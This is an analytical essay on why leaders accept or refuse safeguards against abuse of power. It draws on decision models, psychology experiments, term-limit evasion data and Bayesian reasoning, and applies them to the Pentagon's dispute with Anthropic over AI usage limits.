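The cheaper a safeguard is, the smaller the risk needed to justify it. In the charity example, a second signature that cost £500 over ten years would be worthwhile if the probability of theft were above 0.5%.

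A modest annual risk quickly accumulates past thresholds like these. Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance that control of an organisation passes to somebody willing to abuse it. The chance that this doesn't happen in ten years is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 percent.

An annual risk of 10 percent is a pessimistic assumption. If an office changes hands every four years on average and one successor in twenty would abuse it, the annual risk is 1.25 percent and the chance of ten years without abuse is about 88 percent. The 10 percent calculation also treats each year's risk as independent, although some organisations are consistently better than others at choosing leaders. If an organisation is equally likely to have an annual risk of zero or of 20 percent, the average is still 10 percent, but the chance of ten years without abuse rises from about 35 percent to about 55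 percent. Even in the first example, the risk over the decade is 12 percent, which may be too high if the harm would be grave and the safeguard would impose little burden.

The present leader's honesty affects these figures only while she remains in charge. An American president who wins two elections has to leave after eight years, so he knows that somebody else will have to keep any promise that lasts longer. An institution can also change its position under the same leader. The Pentagon turned against Anthropic's usage limits within six months of signing an agreement with the company, under the same defense secretary.

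### How well people foresee their own conduct

Leaders who say that they will not change are making a prediction about themselves. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) tested such predictions in six studies with more than 19,000 adults, most of them recruited through the website of a popular television show. In the largest study, 7,519 people aged 18 to 68, about 80 percent of them women, completed a short personality questionnaire. The researchers then randomly assigned them to complete it again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years' time. They compared the change that 30-year-olds predicted with the change that 40-year-olds remembered, and did the same across the other ages. The older groups remembered more change than the younger groups predicted.

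The gap between predictions and memories was small for personality, with a regression coefficient of −0.14, where zero would mean no gap. It was −0.19 for preferences such as a favourite food or hobby, in a study of 7,130 people, and much larger for core values, at −0.46, in a study of 2,717. The result for values is the most relevant of the three because values matter most to a promise not to abuse power. The gap in values narrowed with age but was still −0.34 among people aged 50 and over, who hold many of the senior posts in governments and companies.

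The evidence that people underestimate how much they will change has an obvious weakness, because it relies on their memories of their past selves. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the effect would be easier to believe with data on actual change instead. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to address this concern with a separate survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 American adults twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the two measurements agreed at 0.52. Among their own participants, current and remembered personalities agreed at 0.51, while current and predicted personalities agreed at 0.65. This suggests that the memories were about right and that people predicted too little change.

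The comparison is weaker than it looks, because two questionnaires completed ten years apart will differ somewhat through random error even if the person hasn't changed. The team also repeated the personality study twice with new participants. The earlier participants might have expected to change without being able to say how, so in the larger repeat 1,163 people simply estimated how much they had changed or would change, and the same gap appeared. Both repeats came from the same team and website, so they do little to show that the result holds for other groups.

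A sincere promise to resist temptation can fail because the person making it misjudges their own self-control. *The restraint bias* (Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt, 2009) reported four studies in which people overestimated their ability to control their impulses and so exposed themselves to more temptation. In one study, participants chose a snack that they could eat at any time, but if they brought it back uneaten after a week, they would receive four euros and keep the snack. According to Live Science's *Temptation Harder to Resist Than You Think, Study Suggests*, people who had just eaten chose more tempting snacks than hungry people did, and fewer of them brought the snack back. Those who had just eaten had predicted their self-control when they didn't need it, much as a leader does when promising restraint in quiet times.

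Another of the studies, which bears more directly on the refusal of safeguards, followed 55 people who had stopped smoking for at least three weeks, as The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported. Those who were most confident of their self-control took fewer precautions. National Geographic's *People who think they are more restrained are more likely to succumb* adds that they were less likely to ask others not to smoke around them and more likely to keep cigarettes nearby. Four months later, the confident people were more likely to have relapsed. In an announcement by the Kellogg School of Management, Nordgren himself suggested that one might ask how much oversight business and political leaders need.

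The study did not test that idea, and its sample of 55 smokers was small. No direct replication seems to have been published. Many psychologists believed in ego depletion, a related theory that using self-control on one task leaves less of it for the next, until 36 laboratories tested it on 3,531 people. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) reports a difference of only 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. This result is a reason to be cautious about a single small study in the same field, though it doesn't refute the restraint bias, which is a separate claim.

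### What students did with a little power

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, tested whether people given power kept to standards they had just endorsed. Students at a Swiss business school first chose which division of money a responsible leader should impose on a follower. The standard division gave the leader 100 points and the follower 70. A selfish division gave the leader 150 and the follower only 10, which also reduced the total. Only about 3 percent of the students endorsed the selfish division, and the researchers told everyone the poll result.

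The researchers then had 168 students play as leaders for fifteen rounds, with real money at stake. They randomly chose 72 to receive more power as the game went on. These leaders gained two extra followers after the fifth round and, after the tenth, a new option that paid the leader 250 points and left each follower with 10. The other 96 kept one follower and the original options throughout.

Most of the leaders had rejected the selfish division at the start. Among those who had, 47 percent of the low-power leaders never acted selfishly in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 percent of the high-power leaders. People who scored highly for honesty on a personality questionnaire behaved better at first, but the researchers found no sign that honesty reduced the effect of power. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone.

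An earlier experiment by the same team, with 162 leaders who each made a single decision, had a similar outcome. The estimated probability of a selfish choice was 39 percent for leaders with one follower and three options, and 78 percent for those with three followers and four options. Mead and colleagues (2018) later examined why power might have this effect. According to *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018), they linked power in people with high testosterone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. But they also stress that not everyone misuses power.

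These experiments do not clearly show whether power changed the leaders' values, because power also increased their temptation. The new option brought three times the extra profit of the ordinary selfish choice. Having more followers also made each person's loss smaller, since a leader could now gain 50 points by taking 20 from each of three people instead of 60 from one. Students with unchanged values might well behave worse under these conditions, so the results may reflect a shift in power as much as a change in character.

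In the low-power group, more than half of the leaders at least once broke the standard they had endorsed, even though nobody had given them any extra power. They had only said what a responsible leader should do, which is weaker than a promise, and they played anonymously for between $35 and $98. A minister has more to lose if caught, but also far more to gain.

### Presidents at the end of their terms

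Term limits provide evidence about people with real power, because they set a date by which a leader has to leave office. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, studied 234 occasions since 2000, across 106 countries, when a president's last permitted term ended. They counted 60 attempts to get around the limit, of which 40 succeeded. The 60 attempts are about 26 percent of the 234 occasions, although the article puts the share at about a third, or about half without the strongest democracies. Six of the 60 attempts were meant to help a past or future president rather than the incumbent.

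| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Ask the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the old leader can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

These leaders changed the constitution, replaced it, persuaded judges to read it differently or ruled through somebody else, as Vladimir Putin did when Dmitry Medvedev held the Russian presidency from 2008 to 2012. None of them simply ignored the constitution. This weakens the claim that a safeguard is redundant because the law already forbids the abuse. A leader with enough support can often change the law and then lawfully do what it used to forbid. In 46 of the 60 attempts, the leader had first come to office through democratic elections.

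Leaders' earlier statements were not a reliable guide to whether they would leave office. President Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz of Mauritania said in 2016 that he had no plans to scrap his country's term limits. Members of his party later petitioned for an amendment to remove them, but he kept his word and left. Versteeg and colleagues use him as an example of how hard it is to be sure that a leader will leave until he has done so.

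The peace deal that ended twelve years of civil war in Burundi limited presidents to two terms. President Pierre Nkurunziza ran for a third in 2015 anyway, with the approval of the country's highest court, and stayed in office after deadly protests and a failed coup. Paul Kagame of Rwanda was more ambiguous, telling Rwandans that they did not need "an eternal leader" as he agreed to run again under an amendment that could keep him in office until 2034.

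The figures show what presidents did but not what they first intended. Some may have planned to stay from their first day, and those cases would not be examples of sincere promises that failed. Staying on is not always an abuse, either. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) describes a term limit as a precommitment by the whole political community, which gives up its ability to keep a popular leader. Voters who support an amendment in a free referendum are therefore releasing themselves, as well as the president, from that commitment. Cases are harder to judge when the president also controls the courts, the press or the vote count.

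### How far this applies to companies

The term-limit figures are not a sound basis for estimating how often chief executives will break their word. Few companies limit their leaders' terms, and a company answers to courts and police that it doesn't control. Its customers can also leave, and its owners can often dismiss its managers. On the other hand, a company's declared policy is usually easier to change than a constitution. Most of the presidents who wanted to stay in office needed a large legislative majority or a referendum, whereas a chief executive may need only the board's agreement and can sometimes act without it.

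Time inconsistency carries over more directly to companies, because it requires only that customers, employees or regulators act on what they expect the company to do. The argument about successors also carries over more directly, because a company can change hands in a single sale, and the buyer may acquire its models and its customers' data without sharing the seller's scruples.

Patell and Guest focus on states, even though companies lead the development of AI. They argue that governments may buy the most powerful systems or become closely involved with the firms that build them, and that rival countries may assume such ties even where none exist. Patell and Guest's inequality is still useful for thinking about a company. A rival state's alternative to trusting the United States is war, while a regulator's alternative to trusting a company may be an inspection. Because an inspection does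 far less harm than a war, the regulator has reason to insist on one even when the risk of misconduct is much smaller.

The sincerity of the company that proposes the limits doesn't settle the matter either. Dario Amodei's good faith could not resolve the Pentagon's worry about future models, because he may change his mind or someone else may one day run Anthropic. The Pentagon's own tests of each new model protect it better, because they don't depend on who runs the company or what that person intends.

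## Why might a leader with no bad intentions still refuse?

A leader can accept that honest promises sometimes fail and still reject a particular safeguard because she expects it to do more harm than good. She may think abuse is less likely than her critics believe.

### Two correct calculations

A leader with no bad intentions might refuse a safeguard because she trusts herself more than outsiders trust her. Suppose the safeguard would reliably prevent an abuse that would do 1,000 units of harm, but would also have a 5 percent chance of blocking an act that her country or company needs, which would do 100 units of good. The expected loss from blocking that act is 0.05 × 100, or 5 units. An outsider who puts the chance of abuse at 2 percent expects the safeguard to prevent 0.02 × 1,000, or 20 units of harm, so he wants it. The leader puts the chance that she will commit the abuse at 0.1 percent,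 so she expects the safeguard to prevent only 1 unit of harm, and she refuses.

The leader and the outsider have both reasoned correctly from their own estimates. The safeguard breaks even when the chance of abuse is 0.5 percent, so they disagree only about whether the true chance is above or below that. The leader may know herself better than the outsider does, but if her estimate covers only her own conduct, it leaves out her staff and her successors. If she thinks there is a further 1 percent chance that one of them would commit the abuse, the safeguard is worth about 11 to her and she should accept it.

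A leader may also know better than the outsider proposing a safeguard how much harm it could do. People who have never run an intelligence agency or a large company may not realise how often it has to do something unusual. If the chance of blocking a needed act were 25 percent instead of 5, the expected harm would be five times as large, and the outsider should withdraw his proposal.

### What flexibility is worth

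*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies how much freedom to leave somebody who will be tempted to misuse it but will also learn things that nobody can know in advance. Its main case is a person deciding how much to save. She would do best to remove all her later choices if she faced only temptation, and to keep them all if she expected only new information, such as news about her health. When she expects both, more protection against temptation means less freedom to respond to what she learns.

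The leader faces this trade-off because only she sees the new information. If an outsider could verify it, a contract could allow extra spending exactly when it is justified, and she would lose nothing by signing. Her argument for flexibility is therefore strongest when she can't prove that an emergency is real.

Amador and his co-authors apply the same mathematics to governments. Citizens' welfare is θU(g) + W(c), where g is public spending, c is private consumption, and θ is how badly the country needs public services that year. Only the government observes θ. It maximises (1/β)θU(g) + W(c), where β is less than 1, so it always values public spending more than the citizens do. In this model, a constitution is a list of the spending levels the government may choose.

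Citizens always gain from some upper limit on spending, because a biased government's highest requests exceed what citizens would want even in the worst year, so citizens lose nothing useful by forbidding them. Under a condition on how θ varies, the best constitution is a simple cap below which the government chooses freely.

In the model, the best cap is the amount that citizens would want on average across the occasions when it binds. Suppose θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and twice its average. If the government values public spending twice as highly as citizens do, the best cap binds two thirds of the time. It binds a third of the time if the government values spending 25 percent more highly than citizens do, and one time in eleven if the difference is 5 percent, while an unbiased government needs no cap.

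A leader who says she has no bad intentions is in effect claiming to be the unbiased government in the model, and if she is right, the model supports her refusal. But a bias of 5 percent is enough to justify a loose cap, so her critics can want one without thinking she is wicked.

The model suits abuses that are a matter of degree, such as spending too much or detaining people for too long. It is less helpful when the motive determines whether an act is proper. A police officer who looks up a politician's address may be investigating a threat against the politician or planning to threaten him, and a cap on the number of searches cannot separate the two. Halac and Yared extend the model to shocks that last for more than one period. They point out that a fiscal constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every contingency, so some discretion may be best.

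### Leaving a rule at a price

*How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) gives the penalty for breaking a promise as a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments. The stronger the commitment, the greater the penalty for departing from it, even when departing is right. An escape clause sets the penalty high enough to discourage casual departures but low enough to permit necessary ones.

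Susanne Lohmann, a political scientist, modelled such a clause in 1992. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but it can dismiss her if it accepts some political damage. In ordinary times the damage would outweigh the benefit, so the banker keeps inflation low. After a severe shock, dismissing her would be worth the damage. The banker knows this, so she gives way just enough to keep her job. The government gets lower inflation on average and some help in emergencies, and it never has to dismiss her.

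An escape clause can also change the answer in the numerical example. Suppose the leader may set the safeguard aside if she explains herself publicly and submits to an inquiry, a burden equivalent to a loss of 15 for her. She would accept that burden to carry out a needed act worth 100, so her expected loss from the safeguard falls from 5 to 0.05 × 15, or 0.75. That is less than the benefit of 1 that she herself sees, so she should now accept the safeguard. It still works as long as an abuser would gain less than 15. An abuser's gain may be that small even when the harm to victims is 1,000, because many abuses hurt their victims far more than they help the abuser.

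It is hard to penalize leaders mainly for unjustified departures from a commitment. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, argues that whether this happens depends on who is watching. Voters can remove a government, but few of them will follow a complicated excuse. After German reunification, the German central bank set policy to suit Germany. France had tied the franc to the mark and might well have been justified in cutting the tie, but its government would have had to fear punishment from voters who saw only a devaluation.

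A specialist audience can tell a good excuse from a bad one, though it has fewer ways to punish. From 1973 the Bundesbank announced a target for the money supply every year and regularly missed it. It explained each miss to the bankers, unions and economists who followed its policy, and its reputation did not suffer. A leader who fears punishment for a justified departure from the rules could therefore ask to explain herself to a body able to judge her reasons. For secret operations, this might be a legislative committee whose members have security clearance.

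### Being treated as a suspect

People who are willing to behave well may behave less well once somebody imposes a rule on them. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this in a two-player game. The "agent" started with 120 points and decided how many to give to the "principal", who received two points for every one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either require a minimum gift or leave the agent free to give any amount. Each agent stated in advance how much he would give in either case.

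| Minimum the principal could require | Average gift when free | Average gift under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |

When the principal required at least 5 points, agents gave about half of what they would have given freely. When the minimum was 20 points, the principal had no significant loss, because the guaranteed points made up for the lost goodwill. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the decision to control them as a sign of distrust.

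*Hidden Costs of Control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) reports four repetitions of the versions with minimums of 5 and 10, with 476 participants. The effect mostly appeared again, but it was usually too small to significantly undermine the requirement's benefit. A leader can fairly say that distrust does harm, but the evidence doesn't show that the harm generally outweighs the protection.

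The original experiment also suggests a way to reduce that harm. In one version, the experimenters imposed the minimum of 10 and the principal had no say. Agents gave more than when the principal had chosen the same minimum, presumably because nobody had singled them out. This is some evidence for the usual reply that a rule for everyone isn't an accusation against anyone.

An average is also the wrong measure for some safeguards. A rule against grave abuse is meant to stop the rare person who would commit it, and it can be worthwhile even if it makes everyone else slightly less generous. Resentment matters more where outsiders depend on voluntary help. If a company now reports some problems to a regulator voluntarily, a clumsy rule could lead it to report only what the law requires, and the regulator might end up knowing less.

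### Who may bind an elected government

An elected leader may agree with a limit but object to who would set it. Voters lose some control over their government when someone they can't remove decides what it may do. Emil Michael had this in mind when he called Anthropic's position "undemocratic", as reported by Lawfare, an online magazine about law and national security.

The objection applies differently to companies, courts and foreign bodies. A company that declines to sell its product for some purpose restricts only the use of that product, though this matters more when the government has no other supplier, as on the Pentagon's classified networks in February. People who like the company's terms also have reason to want a firmer basis for them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* objects that terms negotiated in private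 have "no democratic input" and will not survive the next political change.

Judges are often unelected too, but a court that enforces a statute applies a rule that elected legislators wrote and can repeal. The objection is stronger when judges strike down a popular policy under a constitution that is very hard to amend.

Foreign bodies have perhaps the weakest claim to authority, and they often have little power as well. The International Monetary Fund lends to governments on condition that they adopt particular economic policies, but Lohmann describes its record of getting them to comply as very poor. She attributes this partly to voters in its rich member countries, who pay too little attention to demand better. An elected government usually has to consent before a foreign body can bind it, so the objection that the body lacks authority is stronger from a government that inherited the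 commitment than from one that signed it.

A statute, such as the one Senator Slotkin has proposed, would avoid the complaint that unelected people wrote the rules. A week before the Pentagon's deadline, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that the deeper problem was "ad hoc haggling" over rules that Congress ought to make. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, would require the executive to get congressional approval before deploying advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. This would leave room for unforeseeable needs, because Congress could consider each deployment as it arose, but it might be slow.

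Senator Mark Kelly also added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Senate panel then approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Panel approval doesn't make the rules law, and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* later urged Congress to include strong rules in the final bill.

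A president can still reply that voters elected him too, and that the constitution makes him commander of the armed forces. He may suspect that a hostile legislature wants to weaken him. These are serious arguments about how a constitution divides power, but they are no longer objections to unelected outsiders.

### False alarms, captured enforcers and precedents

A leader who thinks abuse is very rare should also expect most accusations to be wrong. Suppose an enforcer catches 90 percent of abusers but also penalizes 2 percent of innocent leaders. If 0.1 percent of leaders commit the abuse, about 96 percent of the leaders it penalizes will be innocent. If 2 percent commit it, as the outsider estimates, about 52 percent will still be innocent. A heavy automatic penalty would be hard to defend at either rate.

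The usual protections against false accusations are a narrow definition of the offence, an independent finding before any penalty, and a right of appeal. With these, fewer innocent people suffer, but guilty people have more chances to escape. If an accusation triggers only an inquiry, a false one does much less damage, though opponents may still make accusations just to keep the leader busy.

A leader may also fear that her opponents will take over the enforcer. In Lohmann's account, the Bundesbank was protected from capture because Germany's regional governments chose most of its council and the central government chose the rest. The central government also could not change the law guaranteeing the bank's independence without the agreement of the second chamber of parliament, which the regional governments controlled. This arrangement made it hard for any single party to seize the bank,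 but it also slowed useful reforms.

Accepting one limit may also encourage others to ask for more. A government that agrees to one AI supplier's conditions may soon face different conditions from ten others, and its staff will have to remember which model they may use for what. A leader who considers only a single safeguard will overlook this burden. A statute covering all suppliers would remove most of it, which is another reason for a government to prefer one to separate agreements.

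### Rivals who accept no limit

A leader may refuse a safeguard because it could give an advantage to rivals who don't accept the same limits. AI developers say much the same about their competitors. The risk depends on what the safeguard forbids. A ban on a type of weapon could cause a country to lose a war, whereas a ban on spying on its own citizens would give a foreign army little to exploit.

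Patell and Guest consider the objection that the United States should make no concessions to its adversaries, including promises not to threaten their survival. They reply that restraint would benefit the United States, because a war started by a frightened rival would be extremely damaging even if America won. They cite points in the Cold War when the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace with the Soviet Union rather than to win a nuclear war. Their argument holds only where restraint makes the rival less likely to attack, so it gives no reason to accept a limit that the rival would ignore or exploit.

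A government can also limit itself on the condition that its rival does the same. If two states each commit to giving up a weapon as long as the other does, their separate promises can have the same effect as a treaty. More generally, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that conditional commitments that parties make separately can be equivalent to a joint unconditional commitment. Each state would still need a way to check that the other is complying, which is harder for software than for missiles.

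### Why people rarely choose to bind themselves

Many economists expected that people who foresee temptation would want commitment devices, such as a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if they miss a deadline. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, observes that hardly any such devices are on sale. In most experiments, only a minority of people choose to bind themselves, and few will pay much to do so.

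His explanation starts with a person who has to do a one-hour task. Each morning she learns how inconvenient the hour would be that day. In his main example, that inconvenience is valued at between $0 and $40, with an average of $20, and every day of delay costs her another $5. She tends to put the task off because, when she decides, she counts future costs at only 70 percent of their real value. Beforehand, she can bind herself to do the task on the first day.

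If she binds herself, the task will cost her $20 on average, because she might have to work on a very inconvenient day. If she stays free, the model implies that she will wait for a day when the hour is worth less than about $14.70, and that effort and delay together will cost her about $16. A person with perfect self-control would pay $15, so procrastination costs her only about $1. She is right to decline the commitment, which would cost her about $4 more than staying free.

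Even when a binding contract would help, people who overestimate their self-control see less to gain from one. Setting up the contract also takes time and money, which reduces demand further. In Laibson's calculations, a price of just $5 removes most of the demand, and $3.53 removes all of it among people who overestimate their self-control and whose days are all about equally convenient. Laibson concludes that people may still adopt commitments that are free or nearly free.

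The comparison between procrastinators and leaders is imperfect, because a serious abuse of power does far more damage than a late errand. But this difference makes leaders less likely to commit voluntarily. A procrastinator suffers from her own delay, whereas a leader, like the charity treasurer, would bear the nuisance of a safeguard that mainly protects other people. An honest leader who also overrates her self-control has almost no self-interested reason to accept one.

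People who want leaders to accept safeguards voluntarily should therefore keep the burden as small as possible, for instance by drafting the terms themselves and choosing a trigger that ordinary work will seldom set off. If a worthwhile safeguard can't be made less burdensome, a legislature or a board will probably have to impose it.

### Which objections better design can answer

Some objections apply to any safeguard, however well somebody designs it. Others are reasons to change the safeguard.

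| Reason for refusing | What it counts against | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse is too unlikely to justify the cost | Any safeguard | Only a cheaper safeguard, or a different estimate of the risk |
| Nobody can foresee or verify every need | Any safeguard, to some degree | An escape clause with a moderate price |
| Running the safeguard takes work | Any safeguard | Rules that seldom affect ordinary business |
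| It will punish innocent leaders | Mainly vague rules with automatic penalties | Narrow definitions and an independent finding |
| It signals distrust | Mainly rules aimed at one person | A rule for every holder of the office |
| The author has no authority | Limits written by that author | A statute |
| Opponents may capture the enforcer | Enforcers that one party appoints | Divided appointments |
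| Others will demand the same | Separate bargains | One rule for everybody |
| Rivals remain unbound | Limits that a rival could exploit | A limit that depends on the rival's |

The first three reasons are matters of degree, so a leader who relies on them should at least roughly estimate how the safeguard's drawbacks compare with the harm it would prevent. The other six are mostly reasons to redraft the safeguard, so it is fair to ask a leader who gives only those which version she would sign.

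## What does a refusal reveal about intentions?

A leader may have good reasons for refusing a safeguard, but many people reason that a limit does not burden someone who will never cross it, so anyone who refuses it must intend to cross it. Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, drew this conclusion when the Pentagon refused Anthropic's two exceptions.

### Dorf's inference about the Pentagon

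In *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance*, a post on his blog Dorf on Law, Dorf asks why Anthropic needed exceptions for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons to a term allowing "any lawful purpose". The term arguably excluded both uses already, he reasons, because mass surveillance is unlawful and autonomous weapons would at present do so little to spare civilians that using them would probably break international law. His answer is that the company rightly doubted that the department would read the law correctly and obey it.

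The department's refusal raises the same puzzle, because it would have lost nothing by agreeing to the exceptions if they ruled out only what the law already forbade. Dorf calls it "the obvious inference" that Trump and Hegseth "want to be able to use AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons".

That conclusion is weaker than the title of his post, which uses the word "plans". It is also weaker than the summary of his longer column on Verdict, a legal commentary site, which says the refusal raises the "alarming inference" that the administration intends to pursue both activities. People can want to be able to do something without intending to do it. A couple who refuse to sign away their right to sell the family home may have no plan to move. Emil Michael's memorandum is good evidence that the department wanted to keep its options, but not that it planned to use them. The Contrarian's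 *Trump and Hegseth Want AI Without Rules* asks whether Hegseth wanted to do what the contract prohibited or was "just offended in principle" that a company had set conditions.

### How far a refusal should move an estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. It compares how likely the evidence would be if a suspicion were true with how likely it would be if the suspicion were false.

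Suppose someone asks 1,000 leaders to accept a limit, and 100 of them are planning the abuse it forbids. Of these planners, 90 percent refuse. So do 30 percent of the 900 honest leaders, because they dislike the wording, the burden or the person asking. That makes 90 refusals from planners and 270 from honest leaders, so a refusal raises the estimated chance that a leader is planning abuse from 10 percent to 25 percent. This is a good reason to look more closely, but a leader who refuses is still three times as likely to be honest as to be planning abuse.

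Now suppose the safeguard burdens honest leaders so little that only 5 percent of them refuse it. There are then 45 honest refusers and still 90 planners who refuse, so the chance that a refuser is planning abuse is about 67 percent. The estimate changes only because fewer honest leaders refuse, since planners behave the same way in both cases. Refusal is therefore stronger evidence of bad intentions when the safeguard burdens honest leaders less.

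In general, if p is the chance of planned abuse before the refusal, a the share of planners who refuse and h the share of honest leaders who refuse, the chance afterwards is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × h).

The table gives the result for several starting estimates when 90 percent of planners refuse.

| Estimate before the refusal | If 5% of honest leaders refuse | If 30% refuse | If 90% refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
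| 1% | 15% | 3% | 1% |
| 10% | 67% | 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 75% | 50% |

If honest leaders refuse safeguards as often as leaders who plan misconduct, a refusal is not evidence of intent either way. The conclusion also depends heavily on the starting estimate. Two people who agree about how honest leaders behave can hear the same refusal and put the chance of planned misconduct at 3 percent and 75 percent, because one of them was already deeply suspicious. A critic who thinks a refusal obviously shows bad intent may be relying mostly on his earlier opinion of the administration.

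### Was the limit cheap for an honest Pentagon?

Dorf's inference is strong if the exceptions would have barely constrained an honest department. But he says his column also discusses circumstances in which mass surveillance or autonomous weapons could be legal. In those circumstances, the exceptions would have taken away a lawful option that an official might want to keep for reasons unrelated to spying on Americans.

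Sarah Shoker, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks Anthropic's demands essentially matched existing law. According to The Decoder, she explains the confrontation partly as a show of strength by a department that didn't want to set a precedent for later negotiations. A department with that motive would refuse even a limit that had no effect on its operations. A Lawfare writer who supports Anthropic's lawsuit and calls the government's action "a gross abuse" also criticized the wording of the company's red lines, saying they "need some refinement".

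Dario Amodei gave another explanation in his leaked message to staff. The Decoder reports that he wrote that the "real reasons" the administration disliked Anthropic were that the company hadn't donated to Trump or praised him, and had supported AI regulation. If he was right, officials might have rejected Anthropic's terms regardless of how they planned to use its models. They could have been both politically hostile and planning surveillance, but the more their hostility explains the refusal, the weaker the refusal is as evidence of a plan.

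The specific words an actor rejects can reveal more than the refusal itself. Amodei also wrote that, near the end of the talks, the department offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data", which he said was the one line that exactly matched the scenario Anthropic feared most. The Spokesman-Review, citing the New York Times, similarly reports that Anthropic agreed to let the National Security Agency use its technology on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the main law on electronic eavesdropping for intelligence, but balked at the bulk collection and analysis of unclassified commercial data on Americans.

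If these accounts are accurate, they are better evidence than Dorf's general argument. Officials who disliked taking orders from a company would have objected to both exceptions and most of the wording, so officials who would accept everything except one phrase probably cared about the activity it described. But they may not have been planning to watch the whole population. Government task forces have warned for decades that American intelligence would fall behind if it neglected openly available data about adversaries. A commercial data set bought to follow foreigners may well include Americans.

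The department also kept negotiating after it refused. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael's "very close" email of 4 March included updated contract language and his hope that it would work because he was "running out of time". He announced the next day that there was no active negotiation, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that many people at Anthropic, or advising Amodei, believed they had almost reached a deal. An official determined to keep every option would probably not have come so close to signing, unless the draft was too weak to stop him.

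### When silence should count as bad news

An argument in economics known as unravelling supports suspicion of people who withhold information. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately described conditions under which an audience should read silence as the worst possible news.

Suppose each seller knows the quality of her product, a whole number from 1 to 5 with each equally likely, and can prove it for free. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would gain by proving their quality. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 would gain by proving theirs too. The silent sellers would then average 1.5, so those with a 2 would do the same. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to prove their quality, so buyers should treat every silent seller as a 1.

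Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this argument in a similar laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to guess it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. Senders revealed favourable numbers but often withheld unfavourable ones, so the unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would respond, and senders who expected higher guesses after silence withheld more.

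If receivers guess 2.5 whenever a sender is silent, a sender with a 2 gains by hiding it, and a sender with a 1 gains even more.

Unravelling depends on proof that people can provide without sacrifice, but a leader has no document that proves her intentions. Accepting a limit can substitute for proof only if honest leaders give up almost nothing by accepting it. When they would have to give up a lot, some will refuse alongside those planning misconduct, so it would be wrong to assume the worst about everyone who refuses. The experiment, however, suggests that ordinary audiences are more likely to be too trusting of silence than too suspicious of it. Jin and colleagues found this excess of trust when receivers had no repeated feedback. Voters seldom get such feedback about a government's secret plans, and when they do, it may arrive decades later.

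### Why a planner may gladly sign

If refusal is evidence of bad intentions, acceptance must be evidence of good ones. In the first example, where 30 percent of honest leaders refuse, 630 honest leaders and 10 planners accept the limit, so only about 1.6 percent of those who accept are planning abuse.

This reassurance depends on most planners refusing. Suppose the pledge is so weak that 90 percent of planners sign it, along with 95 percent of honest leaders. Then 90 of the 945 signatories are planners, or about 9.5 percent, compared with 10 percent of all leaders, so observers learn almost nothing from a signature. Refusing a weak pledge could even be a mildly good sign. A conscientious leader may quibble over each clause because she expects to keep the pledge, while someone who doesn't care about breaking his word can sign immediately.

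A signature reassures people when it is a costly signal, an action that conveys an actor's intentions because an actor with other intentions would lose too much by taking it. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A state sinks costs when it bears them immediately, whatever it does later, and it ties its hands when it arranges to bear them only if it breaks its word. A state that mobilises troops in a crisis does both, because it spends money at once and changes what it would gain from fighting.

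Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs are a poor way to show restraint. Suppose access to a powerful AI system is worth 10 to any leader, and abusing it would be worth a further 50 to a planner. A leader who doesn't accept the supplier's condition gets no access.

| Condition for access | Honest leader's gain | Planner's gain if he commits the abuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 60 |
| A fee of 8, payable at once | 2 | 52 |
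| A penalty of 100 for abuse, with a one in five chance of detection | 10 | 40 |
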